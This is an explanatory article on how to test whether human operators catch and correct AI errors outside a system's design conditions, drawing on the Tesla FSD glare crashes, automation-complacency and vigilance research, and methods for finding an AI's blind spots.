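# Testing whether human operators notice and correct AI errors outside the conditions a system was built for

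## Blind spots, boundary conditions and the operator's task

Human oversight of an AI system means a person watches or reviews what the system does and steps in when it goes wrong. Medicine, driving, defence and software development rely on it where errors can do serious harm. Oversight matters most when the system meets a situation its developers did not build it for, because it may keep running with no outward sign of trouble. Testers can run experiments to see whether people notice in time and then do the right thing, using methods from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), machine learning and safety engineering.

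Just after 5 p.m. on November 27, 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane, according to a state police account carried by KQED. A Toyota stopped, and two people got out to help with traffic control. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died. The Tesla was using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that sun glare caused the first collision. The sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes too, according to news coverage quoted in azbikelaw's *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times.

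The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 and had identified nine such crashes by March 2026. FSD includes a function that should detect impaired camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed for *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), this function failed to detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers "may have been unaware" that the system could not handle the glare, fog or dust, or that they had to avert the hazard themselves. The agency was still calling the defect "alleged" at that point.

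### Boundaries and blind spots

The driver in such a crash is the *operator*, the person who uses, supervises or can override an AI system and has to correct its errors. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI's markings on them is also an operator, and so is a programmer who reviews an AI agent's changes to software.

*Boundary conditions* are the limits of the situations and inputs for which developers designed, trained and tested a system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of international rules for approving driver-assistance systems in cars, contains a legal version of this idea. It defines "system boundaries" as the verifiable or measurable limits that a manufacturer sets for the assistance, along with the conditions that affect whether it works as intended. A system is in active mode when it "considers itself to be within its system boundaries", so whether it stays on depends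 on its own assessment, which can be wrong. UNECE acknowledges that a system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions and gives this as one reason why the driver must supervise permanently.

An *out-of-boundary error* is an error the AI makes in a case or situation outside its boundary conditions. It is also a *silent failure* if it comes without an alarm, a low-confidence signal or a visible change in behaviour. NHTSA asked Tesla which kinds of poor visibility FSD detects and keeps driving through, which ones make it hand control back to the driver, and which ones it cannot detect at all. Drivers can expect no warning in the last group.

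A *blind spot* is a kind of situation in which an AI makes errors without signalling them, and which its developers or users do not know about. MIT's *Identifying Artificial Intelligence 'Blind Spots'* (2019) gives the example of an autonomous car that cannot tell an ambulance from any other large vehicle. Because the car has often driven beside large vehicles without trouble, it does not pull over for the ambulance. According to MIT, blind spots often arise because the simulations used in training do not match the real setting. Even developers may not know what a system picked up in training, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, and users, who are usually different people, are even less likely to understand its limits. Tesla knew about glare and had built a detector for degraded vision, but the drivers may not have known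 that glare had blinded the cameras at that moment.

Machine-learning researchers use a related term, *out-of-distribution*, for an input that differs systematically from the data a model learned from. The two ideas overlap but are not the same. A model can get an unfamiliar input right, and a hospital can use a model for an untested purpose even when the images look just like the training data.

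Some AI errors occur within the conditions the system was built for, and a tester who pools them with out-of-boundary errors will misjudge the operator's chances of noticing and correcting them. For example, an AI might find 95 of every 100 tumours in the kind of scan its developers tested it on. The five it misses are errors inside the boundary. Their rate is known, so the operator can learn it, and they occur often enough for operators to gain some experience of them.

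That rate does not predict what happens outside the conditions the system was built for. Errors there tend to come in clusters, because a low sun that blinds one car's cameras will probably blind the next car's too. These errors can occur even when the equipment is working properly.

In a gradual malfunction, the system itself changes, for example because a lens clouds over or a sensor drifts, and it starts to fail in conditions it used to handle. UNECE therefore requires a system's detection range, the distance at which it can reliably recognise an object, to take account of wear over the vehicle's lifetime. Comparing a system with its own past performance will expose a malfunction, but not an out-of-boundary error, since there may be no past performance in that situation. Software updates complicate matters because a driver's sense of where the boundary lies, learned from experience, may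 be out of date after an update. Updates can change what an AI does so much that, as HFES argues, operators need new training each time.

### From noticing to acting in time

To correct an error, an operator must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to intervene and carry out the right action, all before the harm occurs. Nuclear safety engineers break down human tasks in much the same way. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, models an operator's response as detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, plus coordination between teams when several must act together. It treats time separately. A task fails if any function it requires fails.

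A driver heading into glare can fail to protect a pedestrian in several ways. She may not notice anything wrong. She may see that the car is not slowing down but assume the road is clear. She may understand that the cameras are blinded but wait because she believes the car will deal with it. She may swerve into an occupied lane, or do everything correctly but half a second late. The pedestrian is in equal danger in each case. NHTSA's suspicion about the nine crashes involves two separate steps. Drivers who did not know that the system was impaired failed to notice the problem, while drivers who did not know that intervening was their job would have failed to decide to act even if they had seen the problem clearly.

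Xing and colleagues put the pieces together in a formula:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Here Pc is the probability that at least one of the mental or physical functions fails, and Pt is the probability that the operator needs more time than the situation allows. Both the time required and the time available vary between occasions, so the method gives each a probability distribution.

The losses add up quickly, even for an operator who is reliable at each step and usually has enough time. In an invented example, the operator is 95 per cent reliable at each of the four functions, so Pc = 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The response takes 6 seconds on average and the situation allows 8, each with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If both times follow independent normal distributions, the margin averages 2 seconds with a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the operator runs out of time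 on 24 per cent of occasions. The overall probability of failure is then 1 − 0.81 × 0.76, or 38 per cent.

The formula multiplies as though the failures were independent, but in oversight they often will not be. A driver who is slow to notice a problem has less time for the remaining steps. In Arizona, the same low sun was in the driver's eyes and in front of the cameras, so the driver was least able to act as a backup when the system needed one. The method's structure transfers to motorists and doctors, but its error rates will not, because they come from nuclear plants with trained crews and written procedures.

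Some failures are determined before the operator does anything. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a NATO working group's conditions for meaningful human control: the person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. In a blind spot, the operator by definition cannot make that prediction.

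### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the operator's problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses chemical plants and flight decks where automatic controllers had taken over the routine work. Designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support. Often that means taking over when conditions become abnormal.

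Monitoring an automated plant does not prepare operators to take it over. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades with disuse, so a veteran who has spent years watching a controller may have become a beginner again. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they should be more skilled than average. They also lack knowledge of the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act at once must do so on minimal information. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation, because the people then monitoring automated plants had learned by doing the work manually and their successors would not.

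Ironically, a company installs a controller because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check its work. If the computer weighs more variables, and faster, than anyone can follow, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond recovery. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". According to NHTSA's account of the nine crashes, FSD failed without making the failure obvious.

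*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on industrial experience and a modest number of studies, and it does not measure how often operators fail. It also concerns controllers whose rules engineers had written down. The problem looks worse in one respect for AI that learns from data, because its developers may be unable to list the situations it cannot handle, whereas the designers Bainbridge described could name many of the tasks they had left to the operator, such as starting up the plant. Training only partly solves this, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault and instructors can teach only general strategy for dealing with one.

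The argument applies more strongly when the operator does less of the work. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice as part of their daily work. The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

### Approving outputs and monitoring a running system

Operators do one of two jobs. Some approve each output. The AI drafts a diagnosis or a change to a program, and nothing happens until a person accepts it. Others monitor a system that is already acting, as the driver does. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which the human sets the goals, monitors operations, and diagnoses and intervenes when something is abnormal.

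An approver who does nothing holds the AI's output back, while a monitor who does nothing lets it through. The approver is also prompted for every case and can usually take longer over a hard one, limited mainly by workload. The monitor has to spot the moment that needs attention among hours that do not, and the time available to respond depends on conditions on the road or in the reactor. The two jobs also differ in the practice they provide, since an approver who judges each case independently maintains the skill.

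Operators can come to approve actions without really checking them. Bainbridge described a similar problem in plants that made operators log readings to keep them attentive: people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Careful checking can also cause problems. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. One person may also have to both approve and monitor. For example, a driver whose car asks for confirmation before some manoeuvres approves those and monitors everything else.

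Two terms for missed errors recur in research on both jobs. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. *Complacency* is reduced checking of a system that has been reliable so far. UNECE expects complacency to increase as systems improve, because drivers trust them more and supervise them less.

### Terms for testing the pair

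Finding out how well operators notice an AI's errors and act on them requires a *joint test*, in which representative operators and the AI do the task together and the testers measure the combined result. Separate tests of the AI and the person cannot show this. HFES recommends joint tests for every safety-critical use, under realistic conditions that include distraction and low vigilance.

Suppose testers give radiologists 100 scans, each with an AI's reading, and 20 of the readings are *seeded errors*, mistakes the testers inserted deliberately. A radiologist who corrects 12 of them has a *catch rate*, the share of AI errors the operator corrects, of 60 per cent. If the radiologist also replaces 4 of the 80 correct readings with wrong ones, those are *false overrides*. The radiologist and the AI together then get 88 scans right, against 80 for the AI alone. Whether 88 is good depends on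 the *unaided baseline*, which is how well the same kind of operator does on the same cases without the AI. If radiologists working alone get 90 right, the AI has made them worse, even though they caught most of its mistakes.

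## Why operators miss AI errors

If a radiologist corrects 12 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate does not explain why she did not correct the other eight. She may have stopped checking the AI's readings, searched the scan but overlooked a tumour, or seen the tumour and deferred to the AI anyway. Different working conditions make each of these failures more likely, so a test that omits those conditions can produce a catch rate that differs from the rate in a hospital.

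### Complacency after steady reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In the study, 40 people flew a PC-based flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

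After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. Some of the constant systems had low reliability, which suggests that both steady and high reliability contribute to missed failures. The effect also depended on participants having other work to do, since they caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, regardless of the automation's reliability.

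Operators probably miss AI errors because they move their attention to the tasks that seem to need it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in novices and experts alike and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Operators tested in a quiet room with nothing to do but check the AI will probably be attentive, so testers need to vary the competing workload. They also need to vary the length of the trouble-free run before the first error, because complacency has no time to develop if errors appear in the opening minutes.

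### Falling vigilance

People who monitor efficiently in 30-minute sessions may miss more in longer ones. In a 1948 experiment by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

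In laboratory vigilance tasks, signals typically make up 2 to 5 per cent of events, according to Grier and colleagues (2003), and they may be rarer still in real work. Grier and colleagues argue that watching for rare signals takes effort, although researchers had traditionally regarded such tasks as tedious but undemanding. In their view, performance falls because this effort strains attention, not because people become mindless. If so, telling operators to concentrate will achieve little. Test sessions should last as long as a real shift, with some errors early and others late, because a 20-minute session cannot show how operators perform in the third hour.

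### Rare errors and visual search

The signals in vigilance tasks like Mackworth's come and go, but a screening image such as a mammogram stays in view until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. The radiologist could always look for longer, but people tend not to when targets are rare.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, similar to an X-ray of a suitcase. Observers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but about 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. This tendency to miss more targets when prevalence (the share of cases that contain a target) is low is called the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists,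 airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards all show it.

Observers who rarely find anything give up on each image sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. Researchers disagree about what else causes misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, attribute many misses to haste, because people who had got used to answering "nothing there" often corrected themselves when allowed to. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches at 10 and 50 per cent prevalence in 60 people and attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. The cause matters in practice because letting people correct their answers helps those who were hasty but not those who were thinking about something else.

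The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, and only one improved detection. That remedy, bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on the answers, also increased false alarms.

People miss more targets when targets are rare overall, and they also miss more of any particular kind that is rare. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An operator who is well practised at catching an AI's common errors may therefore still miss the rare ones that come from its blind spots.

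A test with seeded errors will probably overstate the catch rate if one reading in five is wrong in the test but only one in a hundred is wrong at work. At a realistic error rate of 1 per cent, a test needs 2,000 readings to include 20 errors. Testers who cannot run that many for every operator can test some operators at a lower error rate to see how far the catch rate falls.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

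People's judgements drift towards whatever answer they see first. In the classic demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Although the wheel had nothing to do with the question, the median estimate was 25 per cent when it stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

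An AI's answer usually contains information, so it is often sensible for operators to move towards it. But Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, describes people starting from the AI's recommendation and then gathering information to agree or disagree with it, which invites confirmation bias. Their judgement is then no longer an independent check. Suppose an AI errs on 5 per cent of cases and an unaided operator would get 80 per cent of those cases right. An independent check by that operator would leave an error rate of 1 per cent. If seeing the AI's answer cuts the operator's success on those cases to 50 per cent, the error rate is 2.5 per cent.

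Automation bias can produce errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent them. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) question whether complacency should be the default explanation for omissions. In their example, a tool that highlights targets on a radar screen fails to highlight one, and even an experienced operator may miss it, though she would have found it unaided. She might have been searching hard the whole time while the highlights drew her eyes elsewhere.

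Testers can separate anchoring from poor skill by giving the same cases to two groups of operators, one that records its own answers before seeing the AI's and one that sees the AI's answers first. They should plant both false alarms and misses in the AI's answers, because following a wrong mark and overlooking an unmarked tumour are different mistakes.

### Losing track of the situation

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. The standard definition, which the National Academies quote from Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A driver might see brake lights, understand that traffic has stopped, and foresee a collision. Someone who sees the lights but has not followed the traffic may be slow to foresee the collision.

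Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, a program built on rules from human specialists. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness were slower to make decisions. The amount of control operators had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing. People watching a program work out a route can skip some of the facts they would have to take in to work it out themselves, which is known as the *out-of-the-loop* problem.

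Operators may not realise that they have lost track of what is happening. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's ratings of their own situation awareness and objective measures of it. Asking participants afterwards whether they felt aware is therefore a weak substitute for pausing a driving simulation, for example, and asking where the other cars are. Testers should also vary how much of the task the operator still performs. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment with 30 people in which operators recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the task themselves.

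### What happens as automation does more

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to see whether more automation generally helps while it works and hurts when it fails. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. They treated a task as having four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more within one stage or took over later stages. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that ranges from −1 to +1.

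| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Human-factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six studies that covered this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The second figure is fragile because only two of the six studies contributed data on breakdowns, and both were conducted by researchers who also wrote the meta-analysis.

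All but four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students as participants. Results also varied considerably between experiments. In Endsley and Kaber's, the ranking by degree of automation had almost no correlation with manual recovery (+0.03), and awareness rose with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with Kaber, doubt that findings of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. Most importantly for silent failures, the breakdown measure starts after the automation has stopped completely, so it does not cover the additional problem of noticing that a running system is giving wrong answers. The meta-analysis supports testing an AI that recommends actions separately from one that only displays its analysis, but it does not provide an expected catch rate for either.

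### Wrong ideas about where the AI errs

Operators cannot check everything equally, so they need an idea of when the AI is likely to be wrong. This is part of their *mental model*, the picture people use to understand and predict a system. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested what makes a mental model easy to learn. Online workers inspected simulated products for defects, and for each product they could accept an AI's recommendation or do the work themselves. The experimenters controlled which product features made the AI err.

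Participants did better when a simple rule described the errors and the AI erred every time the rule applied. They did worse when errors were partly random or when there were more features to consider. So one AI can be much harder to supervise than another with the same accuracy. But the participants learned from repeated feedback in a small artificial world, while an operator facing an error outside the conditions the system was built for may never have seen one like it.

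Outside the laboratory, people often form inaccurate ideas of how AI systems work. Endsley cites 2021 work by Druce and colleagues in which people adopted highly inaccurate ideas and resisted correction, even when explanations were available. A software update can also make an accurate understanding out of date.

A tester can compare errors that follow an obvious pattern with errors that do not, and novices with people who have used the system for months. Asking operators to predict the AI's performance before each case also helps. If experienced users confidently predict success in cases where the AI tends to fail, their experience has misled them. Repeating the exercise after an update will show whether they have adjusted their expectations.

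### Is it rational to check a reliable system less?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault. Attention is limited, so an operator who divides it sensibly will check a reliable system only occasionally and will sometimes miss a failure. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to show that the operator checked less often than the best strategy requires.

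A simple model illustrates what that strategy might be. Suppose each check costs c, failures begin at an average rate of λ per hour, and an undetected failure does h of harm per hour. An operator who checks every T hours finds a failure T/2 hours after it starts, on average. The total cost per hour is therefore

c/T + λhT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). If a check costs $1, the system fails once in 200 hours and an undetected failure costs $100 an hour, the operator should check every two hours. If the failure costs $10,000 an hour, the best interval is 12 minutes. A rare failure justifies rare checking only if the harm is modest enough, and many high-risk uses do not meet that condition.

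The model also assumes that harm builds up gradually. In Arizona, a driver had perhaps a few seconds to prevent a death, and someone who checks every 12 minutes will almost never be looking during a particular two-second window. For such failures, the operator has to watch continuously or have a warning that works. Drivers also learn the failure rate, λ, from ordinary journeys, but it may be many times higher in low sun. They can therefore check far too rarely, even if their checking is reasonable given what they know.

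The evidence on whether people check optimally is mixed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compared an optimal checking strategy with earlier data from a flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimal strategy, which counts against the idea that they were simply rational. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit growing complacency either.

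Higher stakes do not fully prevent operators from missing rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared the effects of a target's reward and its frequency, and found that frequency affected performance more. Larger rewards did help people find rare targets. Laboratory stakes are far lower than a person's life, but the result suggests that operators will not automatically search hard enough for a rare and disastrous error. Moray and Inagaki are right that a missed error does not prove the operator was careless, but it endangers a patient or pedestrian either way, so it still matters to someone deciding whether to rely on that operator. Tests should vary the effort of checking and the consequences of a miss, and keep both close to those of the real job.

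### Endsley's five ironies

Endsley took up Bainbridge's argument 40 years later and added five ironies specific to AI. They have quite different amounts of evidence behind them.

1. AI is still not that intelligent, so people must make up for its limits. This is a claim about technology, and Endsley's 2023 description of ChatGPT as only rephrasing stored information and predicting words is out of date. The irony survives in a weaker form, since a far more capable system still needs oversight if it makes some serious errors.
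2. The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people can understand it. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues support part of this, because complicated error patterns were harder to learn. They do not show that more intelligent systems always have more complicated error patterns.
3. The more capable the AI, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings. This has the most experimental support, from the work on complacency and on being out of the loop, although nearly all of it used conventional automation. Endsley also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45 per cent reported more complacency.
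4. The more intelligent the AI, the more obscure its limits and biases, and the harder it is to know when to use it. Experiments support the anchoring that Endsley describes here. Whether obscurity grows with intelligence is a separate question, which those experiments did not test.
5. The more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is to judge its trustworthiness. Endsley argues that fluent prose hides cues such as the source and age of information. The main evidence is a test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 misinformation topics. That shows the chatbot could be wrong, but a test of the irony would have to give people the same errors in fluent and less fluent forms.

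### Noticing an error and not acting

An operator who disagrees with an AI has to decide which of them is wrong. Take a yes-or-no diagnosis on which the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 85 per cent, with independent errors. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 0.77

A doctor who knows only these averages has good reason to defer to the AI when they disagree. But suppose the patient belongs to a group on which the AI is right only half the time, while the doctor is as accurate as ever. The probability that the AI is right when they disagree then falls to 15 per cent, so deferring is a mistake. To the doctor, this disagreement may look the same as any other. The self-doubt that helps her on ordinary cases will lead her to discard correct judgements about patients in this group.

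Correcting an error also takes time. A doctor who rejects an AI's finding may need to re-read the scan, order another test or explain the decision to a colleague, while accepting the finding may take one click. A test that gives participants unlimited time and makes both choices equally easy removes this pressure to accept.

Legal exposure can also give operators a reason to defer to AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice trials that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran with mock juries. Jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9 per cent of the time when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and 78.7 per cent of the time when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. They sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, and also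 when they were told the AI's error rate.

In both cases the AI was right, but a radiologist has to decide before anyone knows that. Even if she is confident that a flag is a false alarm, she may order a scan because overruling the AI would look bad in court if she were wrong. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, but the experiments measured jurors' verdicts, not whether doctors change their decisions. Fear of a lawsuit should discourage her much less from correcting a miss than from dismissing a false alarm, because she can order a follow-up for a tumour the AI missed without ignoring any warning.

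Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, but Bettelheim notes that doctors may not have time to do it. In a joint test, recording what operators believed as well as what they did would let testers separate the errors operators never noticed from those they noticed but let through. Testers can then vary how long an override takes and whether operators must justify it, to see how many of the noticed errors operators correct.

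## Finding the conditions in which the AI fails

A joint test needs AI errors for operators to catch, and those errors should resemble the ones the system will make in use. Testers therefore start with the AI alone. They write down the conditions it was built for, then look for failures within, at the edge of, and outside those conditions.

### Writing down the operating conditions

Aircraft engineers have long used a flight envelope to set out the combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) in which an aircraft type must operate properly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) extends the idea to aircraft systems that use machine learning, and calls for a specification of all foreseeable operating conditions. Developers of automated cars call such a specification an *operational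 design domain*, or ODD. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), an ODD can limit operation to certain weather, places and times of day, and require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent.

A specification is useful to a tester only if someone can tell whether a given case falls inside it. A limit of "less than 4 mm of rain an hour" is therefore more useful than "light rain", which is open to argument. The tester should also compare the specification with the training data, because the two may not cover the same conditions. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that an air force may require a system to work in all weather, but a model with no training data from below-freezing conditions will not be accurate in them.

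Some failures occur well inside the written limits. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes driverless cars that had trouble with lane markings partly covered by snow, which a specification might exclude. It also describes vision systems that could not read a traffic sign, even on a sunny day, because a branch hid part of it, and few specifications would mention branches.

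Testers can push each condition past its stated limit and see how quickly performance falls. A system approved for 4 mm of rain an hour might get slightly worse at 5 mm or stop detecting pedestrians altogether. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest designing for a safety margin around the expected conditions, because a system may not detect that it has reached their limits. They also acknowledge that there is no settled way to validate an operational design domain.

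### Why tests cannot cover every combination

Testers turn the specification into dimensions, each with a list of values. For an AI that reads medical scans, the dimensions might be the make of scanner, the patient's age group, the disease and the image quality. For an AI agent that writes software, they might be the type of task, the programming language and the size of the program.

The combinations multiply quickly. Suppose a tester of a driver-assistance system lists five kinds of light, six of weather, five of road, four of traffic, four states of the cameras and ten kinds of hazard. That makes

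5 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 24,000 combinations.

Testing each combination once would provide little information about failure rates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than 1 per cent of the time in one combination, the tester needs about 300 tests without a failure, or 7.2 million tests for all the combinations. Adding a seventh dimension with five values raises the total to 36 million.

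*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of only a few values at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures the completeness of a test set by its *t-way coverage*, the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in it. In the driving example there are 469 possible pairs of values, such as fog with a cyclist. Covering them all takes at least 60 tests, because each of the ten hazards has to appear in each of the six kinds of weather. Each test covers 15 pairs, so a tester might not need many more than 60.

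Those 60 tests can include at most 1,200 of the 3,376 possible combinations of three values, so they could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. The Arizona crash involved at least three: a low sun, a car driving toward it and people standing in the road. Testers also have to divide continuous conditions into bands, which can hide failures. If "low sun" means anything below 20 degrees, a test at 15 degrees counts as covering it, even if the cameras fail only below 8.

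Cases of a rare combination can also be hard to obtain. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) uses an image generator to create them from text descriptions, but testers then have to check that the images match the descriptions. Coverage figures also leave out any dimension that nobody listed. A tester who forgot about the angle of the sun could still report full coverage of the other dimensions, so testers also need methods that can find failures they did not anticipate.

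### Paying people to find confident errors

Checking a random sample of outputs is a poor way to find rare errors. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, give the example of a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. If fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5 per cent of those, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss. Checking the pages on which the classifier is least confident finds errors faster, but these are *known unknowns*, which the low confidence already flags. The dangerous errors are *unknown unknowns*, which the classifier makes with high confidence.

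Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. The first version of the game did not work well because workers had to wait up to several hours for other people to judge their submissions, so they could not tell how they were doing. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers went for the easiest errors, which were harmless pages flagged as hate speech. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

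The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error, and trusted judges checked the submissions. Workers earned up to 50 cents for an error, with higher payments when the classifier was more confident, so they now had a reason to look for the worst mistakes.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with a standard check that samples equally from each band of confidence. For hate speech, 27 per cent of the game's submissions exposed an error, against 9 per cent of the pages in the standard check. For adult content, the figures were 25 and 16 per cent. A quarter of the errors found in the game were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100 per cent confidence, while the standard check mostly found pages it had only narrowly misjudged. The game's errors had enough in common for another model to learn from them, which suggests that workers had found systematic weaknesses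 as well as isolated mistakes.

These percentages do not estimate how often the classifier fails in use, because the workers were trying to make it fail. The game also depends on which examples players can think of and obtain. A radiologist cannot find a scan of a rare tumour as easily as anyone can find an offensive web page. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* guides players more by showing them a simple rule that approximates how the model makes its confident predictions and challenging them to contradict the rule.

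### Searching a pool of cases

When testers have a large pool of cases but can find the right answer for only some of them, an algorithm can choose which to check. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that learned to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in those pictures, so the model may learn to rely on it and then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

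Their method first takes the cases that the model put in one class with high confidence, such as all the confident "cats". It sorts these into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. It then has a person check one case from each group, and after that keeps choosing the group i with the highest value of

u(i) + b(i)

where u(i) is the average payoff from the group so far, counting errors found minus the cost of checking, and b(i) is a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks. The first term sends the search back to places where it has found errors, and the second stops it from neglecting the rest. The averages also allow for the fact that each check uses up a case.

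Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a search for AI errors on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They used half the pictures for training, after removing every black cat and every dog that wasn't black. The search checked white chihuahuas and brown dogs often and white cats less, as it should have. When limited to checking 20 per cent of the cases in which the AI was confident, it did better than checking at random, checking the cases with the lowest confidence, or checking the pictures least like the training data.

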